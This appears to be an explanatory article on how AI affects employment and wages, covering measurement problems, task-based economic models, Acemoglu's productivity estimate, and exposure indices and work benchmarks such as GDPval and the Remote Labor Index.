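# AI and the Labour Market: What Is Measured, What Is Disputed, and Whether It Bears on Catastrophic Risk

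## What counts as an effect of AI on the labour market?

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now drafts letters, writes code and answers customers' questions, work that employers until recently paid people to do. Economists want to know how it changes the number of jobs, what those jobs pay, and what people do in them. Much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things. For example, one researcher can be right that total employment is holding steady while another is right that firms have stopped hiring beginners.

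The subject also interests people who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that guide how AI is built and used. Many of them worry mainly about catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of a global disaster. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or humanity permanently losing control of its future. Ten million people losing their jobs would be terrible, but it would not be a disaster on that scale. It might still be a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely, as a dry summer makes forest fires more likely. People disagree about whether labour effects are a risk factor, and the question is hard to discuss sensibly without first knowing how large those effects are.

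### The outcomes that headlines run together

The unemployment rate can fall without more people finding work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that publishes the official job figures, counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, could take one, and have actively looked for one in the past four weeks. If many discouraged graduates stopped looking, they would no longer count as unemployed, and the rate could fall. They would still be included in the employment–population ratio, which divides the number of people in work by the civilian population outside institutions.

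Neither figure measures hours worked. The official count includes anyone who did any paid work, according to the educational website PolicyEd, so a translator whose week shrinks from forty hours to eight still counts as employed.

Employment rises with hiring and falls with separations, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* splits into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations. The split matters because a firm can shrink without laying anybody off. If 150 of its 1,000 staff leave in a year and it replaces none of them, it ends the year with 850. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals. Some of the layoffs that companies do blame on AI seem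 to have other motives, such as freeing up cash for AI investment or undoing over-hiring from the pandemic.

Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise, as when a firm drops its junior staff and keeps its better-paid senior staff. Pay can also rise while the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, falls. If workers receive 60% of national income, and income then grows by 30% while total pay grows by 10%, workers have more money but their share drops to about 51%. Labour shares have been falling across advanced economies since the 1980s (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025, *AI and jobs*), so a falling share today is weak evidence of an effect of AI.

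AI can also change the mix of tasks within a job. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, such as drafting a letter. *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026) gives the example of a receptionist who proofreads, transcribes and greets visitors. Software can take over the proofreading and speed up the transcription, but it doesn't affect the greeting. The job has changed, but employment and pay may stay the same. SIEPR cites a large Danish study with roughly this result: AI had changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings.

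### Shrinking while growing

Many of the findings that make news concern relative decline, a fall measured against a comparison group. A real case comes from the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ranked occupations by their automation risk in 2012 and checked on them in 2019, across 21 countries. Employment had grown by 6% on average in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half. Give each half 1,000 jobs at the start and the sums look like this:

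| | 2012 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier half | 1,000 | 1,060 | +6% |
| Safer half | 1,000 | 1,180 | +18% |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,240 | +12% |
| Riskier jobs per 100 safer jobs | 100 | 90 | −10% |

The riskier half shrank by a tenth relative to the safer half, even though it added 60 jobs. The relative decline would be almost the same if the riskier half had fallen from 1,000 jobs to 900 while the safer half stayed the same size, but 100 jobs would then have been lost. The ratio alone cannot distinguish these cases. Each person who enters a safer occupation instead of a riskier one also widens the gap by two jobs without changing the total.

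### Where the numbers come from

No single source records both who uses AI and what then happens to them. A report for the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no agency or statistical system, in the US or abroad, with a comprehensive approach to collecting the data needed to measure AI's effects on the labour market. Researchers combine several sources, each of which lacks some of the relevant information.

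The main US household survey is the Current Population Survey, which has run every month since 1940, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. PolicyEd puts its sample at 60,000 households. Because it samples households, it includes people who are not in any employer's records, such as those who have stopped looking for work. But it includes few people from any narrow group, such as 24-year-old software developers, so an apparent drop in their employment may be due to chance.

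Payroll records cover enough workers to track employment by age and occupation each month. The best-known work on young workers in AI-exposed jobs (those where AI could do or speed up much of the work) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. But when people lose their jobs, they disappear from the records, which don't show whether they became unemployed, went to graduate school or joined a firm that uses a different payroll company. That work also includes only firms present in the records for the full five years, so it leaves out start-ups and firms that closed.

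Government administrative records, such as tax and unemployment-insurance files, cover nearly every worker and give exact earnings. Researchers in Denmark can link these records to data on who uses AI at work. American records are less useful because in most states the unemployment-insurance files list each worker's employer and quarterly wage but not their occupation, and researchers wait a long time for access.

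Job postings are available daily and show what employers want, down to particular skills, but they measure only an intention to hire. One advert can represent ten vacancies or none, and employers fill many jobs without advertising. SIEPR reports that postings for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year, but this doesn't show how many of those jobs went to beginners. In the official survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts openings on the last business day of the month but hires over the whole month.

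AI companies' usage logs are the most direct record of how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, matched users' queries to O\*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in about 1,000 occupations, and found that 6.1% of queries concerned the tasks of computer programmers. This figure doesn't show how many of the users were programmers. Chanoi notes that the data include personal use and cover only people who chose one product, that outsiders often cannot replicate the findings, and that the company publishing them sells the product.

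Even basic estimates of AI use at work vary widely. SIEPR lists about 20% of US firms in a Census Bureau survey, over 40% of workers in a household survey, and over 80% of employees in a survey of executives. The figures differ partly because large firms adopt AI more, and counting workers gives those firms more weight than counting firms does.

### From a number to an effect

To call a change an effect of AI, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. They usually use a difference-in-differences comparison, in which they measure the change in a group that AI should affect and subtract the change over the same period in a group that it should not. For example, SIEPR figures show that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The difference is slightly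 negative, at −0.08 points, whereas job losses from AI would be expected to make it positive. Without the subtraction, the rise among the most exposed workers could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Looking at changes removes lasting differences between the groups, such as office workers' generally lower unemployment. Subtracting one change from the other removes whatever affected both, such as a slowing economy. The remainder is AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which nobody can observe. For instance, if high interest rates hurt building workers more than office workers, they could hide harm from AI to office workers.

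Estimates from samples also vary by chance, and a confidence interval expresses how much. Statisticians build a 95% interval by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. As a hypothetical example, if the interval around −0.08 ran from −0.5 to +0.3, it would contain zero, so this would be a null result, an estimate that researchers cannot tell apart from no effect. It would rule out a full-point rise in unemployment due to AI, but not a rise of 0.3 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) puts US employment at 170 million in 2024, and 0.3% of a fifth of that is about 100,000 people. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so a badly chosen comparison group can still produce a narrow interval around a wrong answer.

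A pre-trend is a difference between groups that was already developing before the event under study. Many studies use November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as their dividing line. But the US central bank had begun raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, and SIEPR cites two papers that find hiring in exposed occupations falling after the rate rises began and before ChatGPT appeared. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute some of that decline to AI. Researchers check for a pre-trend by plotting the gap between the groups month by month before the event. A flat line is evidence against a pre-trend, but it cannot rule out another shock that happened at the same time as the event.

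### The 47% estimate and what became of it

The modern debate dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Other researchers followed with competing estimates, and with scores based on comparing descriptions of occupations with the wording of patents or lists of AI capabilities. Within months of ChatGPT's release, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania published some of the first exposure scores for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Studies of payrolls and job postings also multiplied, as did workplace experiments. But when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2025, most of the evidence still concerned what AI might do to jobs rather than what it had done.

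*Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) describes how the 47% figure was produced. Machine-learning experts judged from task descriptions whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. An algorithm learned which job features went with each judgement, such as how much negotiating or original thinking a job required, and then estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations covering 97% of the US workforce. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations with a probability of at least 0.7. Osborne and Frey say that the study "wasn't even a prediction", only an estimate of what was technically possible, with no claim about how quickly it would happen. That is mostly fair, since the 2013 paper expressly declined to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. But it also gave a timescale of "perhaps a decade or two" and called its probabilities a rough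 timeline, so it is understandable that some readers took it for a forecast.

Two later teams started from the same expert judgements and estimated that 9% and 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 70%. They used survey data on individual workers, so two people with the same job title could face different risks. Osborne and Frey doubted that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain why these estimates were so far below their own. They also pointed out that in the OECD's study, the source of the 14%, the median job had a 48% probability of automation. This means many jobs were in the middle of the scale, below the 70% cutoff.

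The 47% figure has failed so far as a forecast of mass job loss. US employment rose from about 143 million in 2010, the base year, to 170 million in 2024, though the two counts may differ slightly in coverage. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article examined occupations that writers on automation often said would disappear, using data up to 2018 and official projections to 2029, and found little support for the idea that job loss had sped up.

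The ranking of occupations has done somewhat better. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that between 2019 and 2024 employment rose by an average of 8% in occupations with low risk scores, and fell by 6% in those with middle scores and 3% in those with high scores. These are simple averages over only 70 occupations, in years that include the pandemic, and a single occupation can change them substantially. Employment of telemarketers fell by 51%, while employment of models, who have nearly the same score, rose by 131%. Without models, the high-risk average drops to about −6%. Average pay rose most in the high-risk group, by 26%, possibly because the more experienced workers remained.

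Of Frey and Osborne's predictions, those about which jobs were safe have held up worst. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they looked back after a decade and asked whether they had underestimated the near-term scope of automation. They judged that they had been right about fashion models because many digital models had since appeared, though this is hard to square with the employment figures. But they had put journalists, scientists and software engineers at low risk, reasoning that machines would not match human creativity and social intelligence without major advances in the technology. Software development is now one of the first places economists look for signs of displacement.

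## Why can automating tasks either raise or lower employment?

If AI halves the time it takes to write a program, a software firm can produce the same amount of software with half its programmers. It could instead cut its prices, win more orders and hire more people. The outcome depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall and on what work remains for people, as well as on the technology itself.

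### The boundary between people and machines

Most research on automation starts from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies to AI. In the model, the economy produces its output by completing a range of tasks, numbered from 0 to N. Either labour or capital (machines and software) can do a task, and people's advantage over machines grows with the task's number. A firm gives task z to a worker if

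w / a(z) < r(z) / b(z)

Here w is the hourly wage, r(z) is the hourly cost of a machine for the task, and a(z) and b(z) are the amounts of the task that a worker and a machine get done in an hour. Each side is the cost of one unit of the task. A translator who earns $40 an hour and translates two pages an hour costs the firm $20 a page, so the firm will switch to software that does the same work for less. Machines do all the tasks below some boundary, I, and people do the rest, so automating more tasks raises I.

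This changes the demand for labour in two opposite ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when cheaper production increases output, since more output takes more of the tasks that people still do. Everyone in the model has a job, so a change in labour demand shows up in wages. If people are equally productive in all their tasks, and the workforce stays the same size, then

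w₁ / w₀ = (Y₁/Y₀ × T₁/T₀)^(1/σ)

where 0 and 1 mark the situation before and after, Y is total output, and T is the share of tasks that people do, (N − I)/N. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can make up for less of one task with more of another.

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks, AI takes over six of them, and output rises by 5%. T falls by a tenth, so if σ is 1, wages are multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9, which is a fall of 5.5%. Output would have to rise by about 11% to keep wages level. Acemoglu sets σ at 0.5, meaning that tasks substitute poorly for one another, and this roughly doubles the fall in wages to about 11%.

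In this model, the displacement effect is the same size however good the machine is. Software that costs 1% less than the workers it replaces displaces as many of them as software that costs almost nothing, but it saves firms hardly any money, so output hardly grows. Mediocre automation is therefore a greater threat to workers than excellent automation.

The effect of automation on wages also depends on the supply of machines. Acemoglu points out that if the cost of renting machines stays constant, automation always raises wages, because output is split between workers and machine owners, so any gain must go to workers. If machines are scarce and firms bid up their price, the owners can take more than the whole gain, in which case wages fall.

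New tasks for people raise N, and in the model this always raises wages. If the example gains ten new tasks for people, they do 64 of 110, or 58%. With the same 5% rise in output, wages end up almost 2% above where they started.

### How much more customers buy

The effect of automation on the number of jobs in an industry depends on how its customers respond to lower prices. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. The economist Joshua Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position might have less legal work to do, so clients would need fewer of them. If each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, clients have to bring ten times as many to keep all the lawyers busy.

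Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed per unit by 30% in an industry with 100 workers, and the price falls in proportion. Sales grow by a factor of 0.7^(−e), while each unit needs only 0.7 times as much labour, so

employment = 100 × 0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 100 × 0.7^(1−e)

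| Elasticity (e) | Units sold (100 before) | Workers (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 84 |
| 1 | 143 | 100 |
| 2 | 204 | 143 |

The industry loses workers if e is below 1 and gains them if e is above 1. At the extreme, e is 0 and demand does not respond at all. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, Imas imagines a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine of the workers lose their jobs.

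The formula makes automation look better for employment than it is, because wages are only part of a firm's costs. If they make up 53.5% of costs, the average that Acemoglu uses, a 30% saving on labour cuts total costs by only 16%. If the firm passes all of that on to its customers, employment falls from 100 to 83 at an elasticity of 1 and to 99 at an elasticity of 2. Employment would be lower still if the firm had to pay for the AI or kept some of the saving as profit.

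The formula also omits effects that raise employment. AI can improve a service as well as make it cheaper, and customers who save money on legal fees will spend some of it on other things, which creates jobs in other industries. Elasticity also does not stay constant over large price changes. With a 90% cut in labour and an elasticity of 2, the formula gives 1,000 lawyers where there were 100, but clients probably would not have enough disputes to employ that many.

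### Which tasks disappear

In *Expertise*, the MIT economists Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation can raise or lower employment in an occupation depending on whether it removes easy tasks, such as filing receipts, or expert ones, such as settling a tax dispute. They assume that people can do any task at or below their own level of expertise, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If software removes the easy tasks, the remaining job is more demanding, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. If software removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

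The paper's main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work in both jobs. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and shelving.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
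|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. To check whether the pattern held beyond these two occupations, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They scored the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised its wording was. Relative to other occupations, pay rose and employment fell in those that had lost easy tasks, while pay fell and employment rose in those that had lost expert tasks. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

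The explanation for employment is less secure than the explanation for pay. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, which corresponds to an elasticity below 1. Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible, and their model excludes it only because they set the elasticity above 1. Other changes over the forty years could also have affected employment, including the growth of large warehouses that need stock clerks.

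If they are right, a rise in employment can be bad for the people already in an occupation, and job counts alone would not show the harm. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply the argument to AI and note that newly qualified entrants tend to lower wages even though automation has made the work more productive.

### Jobs that only work as a whole

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet* reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that radiologists are in greater demand than before. An ageing population explains part of this increase. But radiologists also check scans against the patient's history, decide how urgent each case is and sign the report, and a hospital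 can't use a scan reading unless these other tasks are done too.

When tasks depend on one another, the ones that aren't automated limit what a firm gains from automating the rest. Suppose an analyst takes five hours to draft a report and five to check it. If AI drafts it instantly, the analyst can produce twice as many reports. A faster or cheaper AI would not raise output further, because the analyst already spends all their time checking.

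The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning, which he calls weak links, to whole economies. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In slides for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones argues that an infinite amount of software would make the US only about 2% richer, because software is 2% of its GDP.

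Output gains are larger when automation covers more of the economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited amounts of tasks that make up a share s of the economy multiply output by 1/(1 − s). Output would rise by 2% for software, by 25% for a fifth of the economy and by 100% for half of it. For 90% of the economy, output would be ten times as high. Most of the gain therefore comes when few tasks are left for people.

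The tasks that remain with the worker limit the gain from automation, but they can also protect the worker's job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which output is the product of the quality of each task. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a worker divides the day equally between four tasks and does each with a quality of 1, so output is 1. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33, and output rises to 1.33³, or about 2.4. Output would stay at 1 if the machine's quality were 0.42, and would fall by about half if it were 0.2, even though the worker did the other tasks better.

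In this model, the worker's income can rise as machines take over more of the job, but only until they can do all of it. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, also finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the other steps, while automating every step lowers demand for human work. The shift from higher to lower demand could be abrupt. Imas describes a firm that would have to spend $10 million to automate one more task. If people still do 19 other tasks, the firm has to keep paying them, but if this is the last task, the firm saves their entire wages. Imas concludes that long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, may be more likely to lose their jobs than management consultants, even though AI can already help with far more of a consultant's tasks.

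### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

Acemoglu uses the task model to estimate how much AI will add to total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Under Hulten's theorem, a small improvement in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share of GDP. If a tenth of the economy becomes 5% cheaper to run, productivity rises by 0.5%. Acemoglu applies this theorem to the tasks that AI will affect within ten years.

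| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| US labour tasks exposed to AI, weighted by pay | 20% |
| Exposed tasks in which AI will be profitable within ten years | 23% |
| Share of GDP affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% |
| Saving on total costs (27% × 53.5%) | 14.4% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

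That is about 0.06% a year, compared with the 1.5 percentage points a year that Goldman Sachs had forecast. Acemoglu then lowers his figure to 0.53%, because about a quarter of the exposed tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, have no clear measure of success for an AI to learn from. He guesses that AI will save only 7% of labour costs on these tasks. Allowing for extra investment, he puts the gain in GDP at roughly 1% to 1.5% over the decade.

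On these numbers, AI has little effect on employment or pay. A gain of 0.66% is a weak productivity effect, and AI that affects 4.6% of the economy doesn't displace many people.

Several of the inputs are shaky, as Acemoglu acknowledges. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which he applies to every kind of AI because he has no better estimate. The 27% is the average of two experiments, one of which used ChatGPT-3.5. When he raises the 23% to 30% to allow for rapidly falling costs, the gain is about 0.9%, and it is about the same when he instead adds an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster. If AI became profitable in half of all tasks and saved half of the labour cost, the same formula would give a gain of 13%, although weak links make it less reliable for changes that big.

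Acemoglu's defence is that firms adopt technology slowly. He cites an estimate that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and research suggesting that the gains from digital technologies can take 20 years to appear. The first point is weaker now that about a fifth of US firms report using AI, though using a chatbot takes less commitment than investing in AI. Models have also improved greatly since those experiments. His 0.66% is still a fair estimate of what the AI of 2023 could do, but his view that it is an upper bound is hard to defend.

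*The simple macroeconomics of AI* lists four ways for AI to raise productivity, but Acemoglu's estimate covers only two of them, automating tasks and helping workers with the tasks they keep. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same four channels to examine why he expects much less growth than many other economists. The more important omission is new tasks, which by his own account could add more than all the cost savings. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* reports that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. Spread evenly, that is about 4% of the workforce per decade, close to the 4.6% of the economy that Acemoglu expects AI to affect.

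He replies that AI developers are not focusing on creating new tasks for workers, and that some of the new tasks will do harm. From a study of how much students would pay to be rid of two social media apps, he calculates that manipulative uses of AI could add 2% to measured GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He calls this calculation very speculative, and its evidence is limited to those students and apps. It gives good reason to distrust GDP as a measure of welfare, but does little to justify counting the benefit of useful new tasks as zero.

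Acemoglu excludes faster scientific research because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Jones and Tonetti (2026) include it in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, where they model AI automating research as well as production, and they still find slow growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports their estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Research also has weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

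Jones and Tonetti fit their model to US data since the 1950s, a period when machines took over tasks gradually and never came close to doing most of them. An AI that could also choose the hypotheses would remove the bottleneck Jones has in mind. Coey attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Data from the past seventy years can't show how long they will last.

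## How is a job's exposure to AI measured?

An exposure score describes how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, or how much of it people already use AI for. Acemoglu's estimate starts from the share of US work exposed to AI, and many studies of AI and employment start by sorting workers into more and less exposed groups. Researchers score exposure by judging what AI could do, recording what people use it for, or giving it real work and grading the results. The choice of method matters because an occupation can rank near the top under one and far down under another.

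### Judging what AI could do

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the most widely used scores. They started with 19,265 tasks from the O\*NET catalogue. OpenAI's model GPT-4 rated every task, while human raters covered some of the tasks and the broader activities that the rest belong to. Each task went into one of three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
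| E0 | AI can't halve the time the task takes without lowering quality | 0 |
| E1 | A chatbot alone can at least halve the time | 1 |
| E2 | A chatbot alone can't, but software built on top of it could | 0.5 |

The quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. An occupation's score, β, is the average score of its tasks. If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which six are E1, eight are E2 and six are E0, then

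β = (6 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) / 20 = 0.5

Eloundou and colleagues also give double weight to tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation. In the example, β would rise to 0.62 if the six E1 tasks were the only core tasks, and fall to 0.41 if they were the only tasks that weren't core.

The ratings behind β concern speed and don't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, so a β of 0.5 doesn't mean that AI can do half of the job. An occupation with 20 tasks scores 0.5 if all of them are E2, or if ten are E1 and ten are E0. These two occupations could have very different futures in Gans and Goldfarb's model, where workers can gain from automation as long as some tasks are left for them.

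The half weight for E2 tasks is a convention, and the number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The total is 36.2 million with the half weight, 5.5 million if E2 tasks count for nothing, and 74.1 million if they count in full. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet. Some of that software now exists, though, which settles part of the question.

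The ratings also date from early 2023. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer AI models rate the tasks again, assuming an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs. They then adjusted the results towards recorded use of Claude. Scores for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while those for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. These shifts don't measure AI's progress, because the raters, the instructions and the assumed technology all changed. But they do show that researchers who still use the 2023 scores may be putting some occupations in the wrong group.

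Another weakness is that the human raters knew AI better than they knew the jobs. They were the paper's authors and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. For 81% of tasks, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a chatbot alone could halve the time needed. Each side said yes to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters answering at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. Averaging over all the tasks in an occupation cancels out some of the errors, and the two sets of ratings are much closer for occupations than for individual tasks.

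Felten and co-authors built an older index based on abilities instead of tasks. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, experts assessed AI's progress in applications such as image recognition, and crowd workers judged how closely each application relates to human abilities such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores high if it relies on the abilities most closely related to these applications. Actuaries are near the top, but the index can't show which parts of an actuary's work AI could complete.

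Brynjolfsson and co-authors' 2018 index, suitability for machine learning, is based on tasks. People familiar with the work judged whether machine learning could do it. They probably understood the jobs better than OpenAI's contractors did, but they knew less about AI and answered years before ChatGPT was released.

### Recording what people use AI for

The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and separates automating use, in which AI does a task in place of a worker, from complementary use, in which AI helps a worker do it. Microsoft researchers built a similar score from conversations with the company's Copilot assistant, but matched the conversations to work activities, which are broader than tasks. One activity can cover very different work. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of carrying out financial transactions, which includes both a casino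 cashier cashing cheques and an online merchant emailing confirmations. If many merchants used Copilot for these emails, a score based on activities could make the cashier look exposed too.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined usage data with β to create a score called observed exposure. A task counts towards it only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2 and it appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude, or about one interaction in 40,000. A task that counts scores 1 if all the use is automating, one half if it is all complementary, and something in between if it is mixed. The occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long each task takes.

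In the earlier example, 14 of the 20 tasks are E1 or E2. Suppose that five of those 14 appear often enough in the data, that two of the five have only automating use and three only complementary use, and that all 20 tasks take equally long. Then

observed exposure = (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 20 = 17.5%

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero. In computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, AI could speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure is only 33%. Anthropic presents this gap as room for AI use to grow. But part of the gap comes from the weights. If people used Claude for every one of those tasks, but only as a helper, observed exposure would be only 47%.

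Some of the gap is real. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as E1, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal constraints or the need for special software could explain this, or doctors may be using a different product.

The score reflects how many kinds of task people bring to Claude, and is a poor guide to how many hours of work AI does. A task passes the usage test once enough people use Claude for it, even if most programmers never do, so a score of 75% does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of programmers' work. Because β is based on what older AI could do, a task that only newer AI can do scores zero, however often people use Claude for it. So far this excludes little, since E0 tasks make up only 3% of recorded use.

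Massenkoff and McCrory checked the score against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024–34. Projected growth is 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while β alone shows no such relationship. This is weak support, because the projections are forecasts too, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that past projections have been little better than extending existing trends.

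### Giving AI the work

Neither ratings nor usage logs show whether AI does the work well. OpenAI's GDPval tests this with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Aguirre's *The Empirical Economics of AI* reports that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks. Other professionals from the same occupations compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47%, close to parity with the experts. Several generations of models have followed, so that figure is now a poor guide to what AI can do.

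Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, built with the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 complete freelance projects. Freelancers on the website Upwork supplied the client's brief, the files, the finished work and the price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators look at each AI submission and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The best score has risen quickly:

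| Date | Best AI | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the November figure, along with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In about a year, the best AI went from completing about six projects to nearly 100, so the 2.5% figure is out of date as evidence that AI can't do freelance work.

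In late 2025, the best AI nearly matched professionals on GDPval but failed almost every project on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are well specified. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists Remote Labor Index projects in 3D modelling, architecture, video and animation, where the AI often has to produce several files that fit together, and a submission that is mostly right still fails. Because results differ this much between two sets of paid professional work, quoting a single percentage of work that AI can do makes little sense.

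Neither test covers whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, projects that need contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to assess. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that progress on both tests probably reflects real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can take over a profession.

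Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, came closer to testing a real job. They gave AI models work that their research organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standard they expect of staff. The models had to find the context they needed themselves. In an earlier attempt by a colleague, AI had failed every task. This time the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading criteria. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean the models finished 65% of the tasks, because a research plan can meet most of the criteria and still have a fatal flaw that somebody has to find.

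### How far the scores agree

Researchers have also inferred exposure from the wording of patents (Webb) and from share prices (Tsyvinski, 2026, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several indices on the same list of occupations. The correlations in the table run from −1 to 1, and a positive number means better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed.

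| Index | Correlation with pay | One of its five most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Telemarketers |
| Suitability for machine learning | −0.07 | Concierges |
| Webb (patents) | 0.27 | Astronomers |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 | Interpreters and translators |
| Felten and co-authors | 0.54 | Genetic counsellors |

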